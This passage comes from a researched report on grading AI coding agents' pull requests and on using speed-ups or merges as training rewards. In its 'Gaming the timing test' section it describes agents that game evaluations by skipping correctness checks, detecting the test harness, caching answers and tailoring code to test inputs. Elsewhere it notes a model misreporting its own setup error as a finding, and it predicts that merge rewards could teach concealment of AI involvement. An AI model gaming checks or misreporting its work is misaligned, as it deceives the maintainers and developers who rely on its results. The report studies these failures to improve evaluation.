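On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, so the adjustment adds 10.7 points. Dividing the merge rate by 0.68 raises it by about 47%, which means the original rate must have averaged about 23% (10.7 ÷ 0.47). The other figures in the table follow from that.

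| Average over the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the automated tests | 58% | 58% |
| Patches that maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Merged, as a share of patches that passed | 40% | 58% |

METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches even after the adjustment. The averages suggest a refusal rate of about 42% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

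The adjustment assumes that maintainers are too strict with agents' patches in the same proportion as with human ones. Many of their objections to the human patches seem to have been minor, since they rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But when the researchers counted every patch that met this 80% threshold as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half their automated scores, so much of what was wrong with the agents' patches was not minor.

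The published margins of error understate the uncertainty in the 24-point gap because they don't account for the baseline coming from only 47 patches. The true baseline could easily be 13 points higher or lower, which would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches from their projects' history and accepted them more readily, which would inflate both the baseline and the gap.

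### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the refusals mainly into three groups. In the most serious, the patch didn't solve the issue or contained a bug, so the hidden tests had missed a fault they were meant to catch. In the second, the patch solved the issue but broke other code. In the third, the code was poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or didn't follow the project's standards.

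The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more mergeable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 passed them with poor-quality code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

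The researchers also estimated each model's "time horizon," which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
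| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, but their results differed widely when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact time horizons are unreliable because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long. METR trusts only the general finding that test results greatly overstate the time horizon.

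After adjustment, the gap was 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the large gap at pytest could just as easily reflect one strict reviewer as a demanding project.

It is unclear whether the gap was growing. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate, but this difference was only weakly significant. When the researchers kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error.

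METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and couldn't revise it in response to a review. People usually revise their work after feedback, and agents in live projects can too, sometimes with help from reviewers. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points apply to agents more than a year old.

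### Tests that fail good patches

The maintainers in that study found patches that passed the tests but shouldn't have. OpenAI found the opposite error, correct patches being failed, in February 2026 when it audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark.

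Most of the flawed problems had tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests load a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. Other tests checked things that the problem description left out. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy came from a PR that fixed three issues, but the problem description covers only one.

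This slightly complicates the comparison with maintainers, because METR assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also have failed review. The maintainers in its study found a wrongly failed patch for only one of 27 issues. Those issues weren't a random sample, and OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems where bad tests were most likely, so the two results can both be right. If the tests did fail some good patches, METR's automated scores and merge rates are both somewhat too low.

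The other problem was that the models' training data included the answers. Given a short hint about a Django problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the project's fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of other fixes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

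OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks reuse tests from real pull requests, whose authors wrote them to check one specific change. These tests can reject a different but equally good solution or miss an incomplete one.

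### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, the company that makes Devin, released the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task to decide what a patch would need before they would merge it into their own project.

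| What FrontierCode checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests, which an AI model can adapt if a valid solution uses different names |
| The patch breaks nothing and follows the build and style rules | Commands that build and check the project |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change, sometimes with an AI model's judgement |
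| The code fits the project and is easy to read | An AI model reviews the patch against written instructions |

The check on the agent's own tests would catch those that also pass on the old code, as tests often did in the speed-up PRs that Qi and colleagues re-ran.

The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose one patch meets every blocker and 80% of all criteria by weight, and a second differs only in failing one blocker. The first scores 80% and the second 0%, for an average of 40%.

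One task, in a C++ tool for checking data formats, shows how a working patch can fail. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a maintainer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. The patch failed because using the function for the whole message was required for merging.

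### Scores in late 2026

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a harder version that keeps most of this method. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance optimizations. The reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those of version 1.1. The new version also has 43% more blockers, some of which test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also finds the same bug in similar code nearby.

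| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

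Models that had similar scores on version 1.1 have widely different scores on 2.0. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The 49.1% is the model's average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker scores at most 100% and every other patch scores zero, so the share that cleared the blockers must be at least 49.1%. If the patches that cleared them scored 85% on average, that share would be about 58%.

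FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's audits found overlooked cases in the original. Similarly, METR's maintainers accepted only about two thirds of the human patches. Projects regularly merge code that wouldn't pass a second careful review, so a low score on FrontierCode doesn't rule out a merge.

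People outside Cognition can't check much of this. Lu and colleagues kept the tasks private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training, which avoids the problem that undermined SWE-bench Verified. They report that FrontierCode misjudges patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, but not how often maintainers would agree with its grades if they reviewed the patches without seeing those grades first. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

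### People grading other kinds of work

Epoch AI has had people grade AI models' work on tasks from its own operations by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back these models' work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

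In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as an important finding about those models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed despite the mistake.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. People's judgement separated these models despite their similar automatic scores, as it did GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study with maintainers.

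These tasks are mostly research, writing and design, so they provide little direct evidence about pull requests. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding. They can also reach an acceptable standard, since Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 began to get it right on most first attempts.

Hong also found that the models Epoch tested tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. This is a reason for some caution about FrontierCode, which relies on an AI model to review code quality. That model has a maintainer's specific instructions to follow, which probably helps, but a preference for code like its own could still affect its grades.

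### What these graders leave out

These benchmarks can't measure whether an agent chooses changes worth making, because every task is a change that somebody wanted. SWE-bench Verified uses issues that projects have already fixed, and FrontierCode's maintainers chose their own tasks. An agent in a live project may have to make that choice itself, and correct code doesn't help if it chooses badly, as with the PR that Mattermost closed.

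The graders also ignore who sent the patch. METR deliberately hid this information, which is the right way to compare code. But in practice the sender can matter a great deal, as with the two-line deletion at crewAI. Knowing the sender can also help an agent, since some of the code that operators merge for their own agents would surely have failed a careful review by a stranger.

A patch's score also doesn't depend on how many others arrive that week. The 265 test-passing patches in METR's study addressed at most 95 issues. A live project needs only one fix for each issue, so at least 170 of those patches would have been duplicates, however well written. Maintainers would have had to compare them or close them unread. The study recorded how long each review took, but that time didn't affect the score, and the reviewers were paid by the hour.

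FrontierCode gives agents a project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, much like those a human contributor would have. It doesn't grade whether the project accepts work from agents at all. It might have marked the matplotlib agent down for a fragile speed-up, but not for taking an issue that the maintainers had set aside for a newcomer.

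## What an agent learns if it is rewarded for speed-ups or for merges

Developers can use scores to train an agent as well as to test it. For a performance pull request, the two simplest rewards are the measured speed-up and whether maintainers merged the change. Training only on speed-ups does not reward the agent for checking whether anyone needs the faster code. An agent trained only on merges can score higher by choosing projects whose maintainers accept pull requests more readily, even if its code doesn't improve.

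### A reward for measured speed

A simple speed-up reward has two parts:

reward = 0, if any test fails

reward = log₂(old running time ÷ new running time), if all tests pass

With this logarithm, each doubling of speed adds one point. Unchanged code earns 0, a 2× speed-up earns 1, and a 4× speed-up earns 2. A 1,000× speed-up earns only about 10, so one extreme result can't outweigh everything else in training.

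Under this formula, a patch that works but halves the speed earns −1, which is worse than the 0 for a patch that breaks the program. Unchanged code also earns 0, so an agent with no safe improvement to offer loses nothing by trying a risky rewrite.

Some developers use the speed-up itself as the reward, without the logarithm. The table compares the average reward for four strategies under each version.

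| What the agent does | Speed-up as reward | Logarithm as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the code unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the code 1.1× as fast every time | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Tries a rewrite that is 4× as fast one time in ten and otherwise fails the tests | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Tries a rewrite that is 20× as fast one time in ten and otherwise fails the tests | 2 | 0.43 |

If the reward is the logarithm of the speed-up, the 4× and 20× gambles both score higher on average than the safe 10% gain, although each fails nine times in ten. Rewarding the speed-up itself makes the 4× gamble a bad choice but the 20× gamble even more attractive. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring broken code below any working code.

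### How benchmarks score speed-ups

In three benchmarks, agents try to match speed-ups that people have already made in popular open-source projects. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores a patch by a cautious estimate of the percentage by which it cuts the running time. It reduces the old running times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the new code no longer looks clearly faster. If the new code still looks clearly faster after a 25% reduction but not after 26%, the score is 25%.

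*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) counts a patch as a success only if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the human expert's speed. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2025) gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's. If the expert made a program 5× as fast and the agent made it 1.2× as fast, the agent scores 0.24.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Published results |
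|---|---|---|
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 2.26% for the best agent and 10.85% for the experts, in 2025 |
| GSO | 102 | Under 5% in May 2025, later 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 0.225 for Claude Opus 4.5, where 1 matches the experts |

The 44.1% comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, which doesn't list newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Better tools also help. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed GPT-5.1 which parts of each program took the most time, let it submit up to five patches, and kept the fastest one that worked. GPT-5.1's success rate on GSO doubled from 19.6% to 39.2%.

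The choice of average matters when a patch speeds up one workload and slows down another. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000× as fast and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of those two results is 10×, which looks excellent despite the slowdown. Averaging the logarithmic reward over several tests gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, so it has the same weakness. GSO uses the harmonic mean, which depends much more on the worst results. Here it gives 0.2×, or five times slower overall.

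The harmonic mean can also give bad results too much weight. SWE-fficiency uses it to combine scores from different tasks, with a minimum of 0.001 per task. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored the minimum on one would get 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. Chen and colleagues found that each agent's ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.155 to 0.952 with the same patches.

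GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks but scored only 0.148, so the benchmark's low scores don't mean that agents typically achieve a fifth of an expert's speed-up. Used as a training reward, the harsher version of the score would probably teach an agent to avoid failures, while the milder one would encourage it to attempt more.

A more basic problem with SWE-Perf is that most of the gains from its reference patches are too small to measure reliably. When Chen and colleagues re-ran the 140 patches on different machines, only 11 met the benchmark's own standard every time. An agent trained on those tasks would often be rewarded for random variation.

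### Training on running time

Researchers have already trained models using measured speed as the reward, but on standalone programs rather than pull requests to live projects. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the speed-up as the reward for writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Incorrect kernels get zero. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for rewriting C++ programs. It times them on a simulated computer, where the same program always gets the same time, to avoid the noise of real machines.

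That noise can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which code appeared to run 1.91× as fast as identical code. The logarithmic reward would give that 0.93, almost as much as doubling the program's speed. When Chambon and colleagues re-ran unchanged code on the machines that were also training the model, its ranking against human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average. They moved the timing to separate machines and wrote tests with larger inputs to make differences between programs easier to detect.

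Even then, simply rewarding shorter running times worked poorly. The table shows results on programming competition problems for four versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, all trained with the improved tests.

| What the training rewarded | Correct solutions | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Passing the tests, plus shorter running time | 43.1% | 21.7% |
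| Passing the tests, plus shorter running time on a logarithmic scale | 42.5% | 21.2% |
| Passing the tests and ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions | About 47% | 31.3% |

The logarithmic version, which is close to the simple formula, lowered correctness by about four percentage points and improved speed by less than one. Ranking each program against human solutions worked much better and kept correctness about the same. So a speed reward can teach a model to write faster programs, but the result depends heavily on how the reward is calculated. Ranking needs many human solutions to the same problem, which an open-source project rarely has.

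### What the speed score leaves out

Applying the formula to pull requests from earlier sections shows how little it has to do with what the projects decided.

| Pull request | Speed-up | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| cal.com, date ranges | 85×, as reported | 6.4 | Merged |
| Thoth, delayed loading | 13× for the loading step | 3.7 | Closed, because every session would still load the library |
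| matplotlib, joining lists | 1.57×, in the better timing | 0.65 | Closed, because the task was for a newcomer |
| browser-use, finding page elements | 1.19× | 0.25 | Closed, and the new code missed a third of the elements |
| wavesurfer.js, saved results | None | 0 | Merged |

These rewards apply if the code passed its tests and the timing covered only the step in the table. Timing the whole session would have lowered Thoth's reward to almost nothing, and a test that counted page elements would have caught the fault in browser-use. Better tests wouldn't have changed the result for matplotlib, because the new code worked as intended.

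The formula also gives no credit for code that is easy to maintain. In one SWE-fficiency task, an expert sped up a function in the data library pandas by 1.38× with a small change to how the function reads its entries. GPT-5 mini reached 1.98× by adding a special fast path. Ma and colleagues cite this edit as an example of one that is harder to maintain, but it scores 1.43 on their benchmark, while the expert's edit scores 1.

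Agents showed the same preference more widely, often adding caches and shortcuts for particular inputs, while experts more often reduced the work the program had to do. Over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents also tended to stop after finding a modest gain, which lowers their scores but might suit a maintainer who doesn't want a large rewrite.

Deng and colleagues' system prevents an agent from stopping early. To speed up a text function in the numerical library NumPy, GPT-5.1 first added shortcuts in Python. After seeing where the remaining time went, it wrote a dedicated C routine, and its best version achieved a 5.87× speed-up. Many people use NumPy, so the extra code may well be worth maintaining, but the agent would get the same reward for an equal speed-up to a function that hardly anyone calls.

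The score also leaves out memory use and review time. *SWE-Opt* (2026) points out that current whole-repository benchmarks mostly measure running time and ignore memory, so a cache that fills a computer's memory can still get full marks. A 20-line patch and a 2,000-line patch with the same speed-up earn the same reward, although the longer one would take a maintainer far more time to review.

### Gaming the timing test

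An agent can also raise its score without making the program faster. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common versions. Outside users soon found problems with the results, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

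Ma and colleagues saw similar behaviour while building SWE-fficiency. Some agents wrote code that detected when it was running inside the evaluation, and others tried to save an answer from one timing run and reuse it in the next. In one case, an agent made a data-processing function return its input unchanged. The researchers added checks against the first two tricks.

Shetty and Jain (2025) tried to measure how often agents gamed the tasks in GSO. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch and the agent's patch, and had it vote several times on whether the agent had gamed the task. On average, GPT-5 flagged 30% of a model's attempts as gaming. About 60% of the flagged attempts, or 18% of all attempts, still passed the correctness tests.

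The agents' instructions, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, told them not to optimise only for the example's inputs, but this evidently didn't stop the gaming. GSO's requirement to match 95% of the expert's speed filtered out most of it, leaving it in 1% to 5% of attempts. The simple formula has no such threshold, so even a small fake gain would earn some reward.

These percentages depend on another AI model's judgement. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand while adjusting the detector, but that doesn't show how many cases it missed. The GSO leaderboard now includes a score adjusted for detected gaming.

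Newer agents still do this. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, an agent studied how the checking program ran its code, worked out the structure of the test, and tailored the code to it. The paper reports such shortcuts most often for GPT-5.5, and a Kimi K2.6 agent independently found one of them. The paper examined only a limited number of runs, so this isn't a reliable ranking of models.

They also point out that some specialisation is good engineering. A company that always processes the same kind of file can reasonably optimise for it. Specialisation becomes gaming when the task calls for a generally faster program and the gain disappears on similar inputs. Developers therefore have to specify which inputs matter before they can say whether an agent cheated.

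Most of these cases come from tests of models that had already been trained. During training, an agent would be rewarded for an undetected trick and become more likely to use it again. With the logarithmic formula, it would get about as much reward for a fake 1,000× speed-up as for ten real doublings of speed.

### Training on merged pull requests

Merged pull requests can serve as examples of good code, which is different from rewarding an agent for getting its own work merged. SWE-RL, a method published by Meta researchers in 2025, gives a model an issue and the relevant code and asks for a patch. The more closely the patch's text matches that of the patch the project merged, the higher the reward. A version of Llama 3 trained this way solved 41% of SWE-bench Verified.

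This lets the model learn from decisions that maintainers have already made, without sending them anything new. But a good patch that solves the problem differently gets a low score. The model also sees only accepted changes, so it can learn what accepted code looks like but may not learn when maintainers would prefer no change.

A direct merge reward would give the agent 1 if a maintainer merged its pull request and 0 if the project closed it. Training this way on live projects would require maintainers to review every attempt. Chambon and colleagues' main training runs took 10,000 steps, with about three problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or roughly 480,000 attempts. At ten minutes per review, that would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

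A developer would more likely use past decisions, for example by training a second model to predict merges and using its predictions as the reward. The agent would then learn whatever that model uses to predict merges. In Qi and colleagues' data on performance fixes, the repository's history with agents and the account's standing there improved the predictions more than any group of facts about the patch did.

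### Raising the merge rate without a better patch

Suppose an agent sends 100 performance fixes to repositories that have merged 40% or less of agents' earlier pull requests. At the rate Qi and colleagues observed, those repositories would merge about 33. If the agent sent fixes of the same quality to the repositories with the best record of merging agents' work, those would merge about 84. With a reward of 1 for each merge, the agent's average reward would rise from 0.33 to 0.84 without any improvement in its code.

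By a rough comparison, improving the patches would be a much harder way to get there than choosing a different repository. In the same study, an increase of 0.1 in the share of deleted lines went with about 1.3 times the odds of a merge, which would raise a 33% chance to about 39%. To reach 84%, the share would have to rise by about 0.9, so a patch that only added code would have to become one that almost only deleted it.

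The example depends on a repository's past merges predicting its future ones, but they might stop doing so if an agent deliberately exploited the link. Many of the repositories that merge agents' work most readily belong to people who run those agents themselves, and they may not want pull requests from a stranger's agent. Maintainers flooded with new pull requests would also probably become stricter, as DataFusion's did.

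The agent must also be able to choose where it sends its work. Most coding agents get their tasks from a person, although the one that approached matplotlib was told to find its own. Some training methods, including the one Chambon and colleagues used, compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt is for the same repository, a friendly owner raises all the scores, so no attempt gains an advantage. But a maintainer will merge at most one of 16 fixes for the same bug, so it's hard to compare attempts this way using real merge decisions.

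Developers could create the same bias themselves by collecting most of their training data from projects that welcome agents. The reported merge rate would be higher, but the agent would learn little about stricter projects.

### Other habits a merge reward could teach

Some of the patterns a merge reward could reinforce already appear in pull request data. None of that data shows an agent learning them from such a reward, so the last column of the table contains predictions.

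| Habit | What researchers have observed | What training might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy work | Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 55% of their performance changes | Agents would send more trivial changes and avoid harder problems |
| Finding friendly owners | In the most accepting repositories, developers merged 96% of Codex's performance fixes, usually without another reviewer | Agents would favour owners who merge quickly |
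| Writing persuasive descriptions | Projects merged pull requests with Copilot-written descriptions more often | Agents would exaggerate the benefits |
| Hiding the use of AI | Only 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop disclosed it at the start | Agents would remove signs of their involvement |
| Splitting up work | No direct evidence | Agents would turn one useful change into several small ones to collect more rewards |

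The evidence that persuasive descriptions help is mixed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues of 18,256 pull requests with Copilot-written descriptions. Projects reviewed these faster, but the people who used Copilot for this may have differed from those who didn't. In Qi and colleagues' own data, the style of an agent's description helped very little in predicting a merge, and fixes that reported a measurement weren't merged more often. So exaggeration may help an agent less than it seems.

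The incentive to hide AI use depends on the project. In the Microsoft experiment, telling engineers that a colleague had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, so hiding it would have gained the author nothing. At Godot, disclosure led the project to reject de Icaza's fix. An agent rewarded only for merges would do better there by concealing its role, which the project's rules forbid.

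What an agent learns also depends on whether the reward is the number of merges or the merge rate. If each merge scores 1 and each pull request closed without merging scores 0, an agent that sends 100 pull requests and gets 10 merged scores higher than one that sends five and gets all five merged. Rewarding the rate removes the incentive to flood projects, but an agent could then get a perfect score by sending a single typo fix to a maintainer who readily accepts them.

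### Why closed pull requests make poor training labels

A merge reward treats every closed pull request as a failure. But Peralta and colleagues found clear evidence of a fault in the agent's work in just over a third of rejections. If a developer trains an agent on closed pull requests as examples of bad code, between 31% and 64% of those examples were closed for reasons with no clear connection to the code, depending on why maintainers closed the unexplained ones.

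The two-line deletion at crewAI shows how rewarding merges could mislead an agent. Devin's version would get a reward of 0 and the developer's identical version a reward of 1, so the agent can't learn anything about good code from that pair. The versions differ only in who sent them and when, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour human-looking accounts.

Merges can also be misleading. On a Copilot pull request to GitHub's primer/view_components, a reviewer added corrections before merging, so a reward based only on the merge would credit Copilot with the reviewer's work. Rewarding merges may also reward performance fixes that don't make the code faster. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes, 9 showed no clear gain or ran slower.

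Peralta and colleagues recommend treating unexplained closures separately or leaving them out when judging how well agents perform. Leaving them out would remove many bad labels, but it would also remove some of the clearest failures. Maintainers left no comment when they closed most of the pull requests they had labelled as slop, and an agent should learn not to send those. The right choice depends on what the developer wants to teach. For example, a closed duplicate can help teach an agent to avoid unneeded pull requests, but not to recognize faulty code.

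### Why developers might use these rewards anyway

Measured speed has advantages as a reward. A computer can time hundreds of thousands of attempts without using any maintainer's time, and someone who doubts a result can run the code again. A well-written pull request description doesn't affect the measurement. Large gains are also fairly easy to measure, since repeated timings of the reference patches in GSO and SWE-fficiency typically varied by only a few percentage points.

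Maintainers' decisions are less consistent than timing tests. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. Once developers find weaknesses in a timing test, they can fix many of them by adding hidden inputs or checking more of the program's behaviour. It is much harder to correct for a maintainer who was busy that week or had already decided to reject agents' work.

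But those maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed every test, often because the code was hard to maintain or the tests had missed a fault. At GitButler, the maintainer who closed Copilot's pull request to add a cache knew that the project already had a cache. A reward based on a timing test would have given the agent credit for the second cache if it made the app faster, whereas a reward based on merges would at least have been zero.

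The patches also seem to contain some of this information, since the Claude model that Qi and colleagues tested could usually pick the merged fix from a pair. That result can't be due to a friendly owner, because both fixes in a pair went to the same project. However, some of the merged patches may have included improvements that reviewers asked for.

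## How an agent's objective could count review cost, need and permission

A timing test can't show whether a project needed faster code, and rewarding an agent for merges can train it to look for lenient projects. Developers could instead score several qualities of a pull request separately and require the agent to meet the project's conditions before it submits anything. Researchers tested many parts of this approach in 2026, mostly one at a time.

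### What the score could include

An agent could game any of the six measurements below, so somebody else has to take them.

| Part of the score | What to measure | Who measures it | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Time and memory saved on a realistic workload | The project picks the workload, and a separate machine runs it | Tailor the code to inputs it has seen |
| Unchanged behaviour | Whether old and new code give the same output on hidden inputs | An automated test system | Describe an accidental change as intended |
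| Need | Whether a maintainer has agreed that the project wants this change | Maintainers, in an issue | Open an issue and cite it as demand |
| Patch size and added machinery | Changed lines, and new caches, options or dependencies | A program counts lines, and a reviewer judges the machinery | Leave out tests, or split one patch into several |
| Expected review time | Minutes that people will spend reading, testing and replying | A model trained on times that maintainers agreed to record | Send work to projects that barely review it |
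| Response to feedback | Whether a revision fixes what the reviewer raised, and after how many rounds | The reviewer, with hidden tests | Leave in an easy fault to get credit for fixing it |

The choice of workload can reverse the result, as it did at java-util, so an agent that chose its own workload could choose which result to report. Qi and colleagues suggest giving maintainers a measurement they can rerun.

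A linked issue is weak evidence of need, since most slop PRs had one too. Even when the problem is real, the project may not want a particular fix. Lamb describes several contributors who sent DataFusion patches for subqueries (database queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and began designing a general solution. An agent would have needed the maintainers to agree to its approach, as well as proof that a query failed.

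Patch size should probably get little weight in the objective. Merged performance fixes tended to delete a larger share of lines, but Qi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether changing a fix's shape would change whether it is merged. An agent rewarded for deletions could also remove useful tests or comments.

Review time is the hardest part to measure because projects rarely record it. A PR can wait a week without anyone looking at it, so *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counts comments and reviews rather than elapsed time. It describes two common outcomes for agents' PRs: an instant merge, or repeated rounds of revision that fail. But few comments can also mean nobody looked closely. Lamb says maintainers increasingly seem to approve PRs solely because a coding agent approved them.

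*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) offers a way to measure how well coding agents respond to feedback. It gives a coding agent a patch and a set of review comments, lets the agent revise the patch, and runs tests on the result. The benchmark grades tools that write reviews, so it uses the same coding agent each time. Developers could instead grade coding agents by keeping the comments fixed and changing the agent.

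### Conditions that a speed-up can't buy

Some of a project's requirements work better as rules than as parts of a score. However good its patch is, an agent should have permission to contribute, disclose its role where the project asks, stay within any limit on open PRs, and accept a refusal.

If a developer used the logarithmic speed-up reward and subtracted three points for ignoring a ban on AI contributions, any speed-up above 8× would outweigh the penalty. Copilot's 13-fold speed-up at Thoth would do so, although it saved almost no time overall. An error in measuring speed-up could therefore cause an agent to be rewarded for contributing against the maintainers' wishes.

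A reasonable argument for treating these requirements as costs is that rules can be vague or out of date, and a project might welcome an exception for an urgent security fix. A strict ban also kept de Icaza's tested bug fix out of Godot. If breaking a rule counted as a cost, an agent could weigh a minor breach against a large benefit, as people sometimes do.

For many ordinary rules, it makes sense to penalize a violation rather than forbid it. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned 823 requirements from 12 projects into automatic checks. One of them, from SymPy, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. It would be wasteful to discard a good fix because that line is one character too long, since anyone can shorten it in seconds.

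Scoring an attempt zero for any breach would also make it hard for an agent to learn. The agents in that study broke 43.1% of the requirements that applied. If a task had ten requirements and an agent broke each one independently at that rate, it would meet all ten only about 0.4% of the time. Almost every attempt would score zero, so the scores would rarely distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

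Permission rules decide whether maintainers have to review the work at all. Maintainers can easily shorten a commit message, but they can't recover the time spent on a PR they had asked people not to send. In an emergency, an agent could tell its operator about the problem, and the operator could ask the project for an exception. That still takes some of the maintainers' attention, but it leaves the decision with them.

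Breaking one of these rules should also score lower than submitting nothing. FrontierCode gives zero to a patch that fails a maintainer's essential requirement, which works for a benchmark. But in training, if a banned submission and no submission both scored zero, an agent would lose nothing by submitting anyway.

### Whether agents follow the rules now

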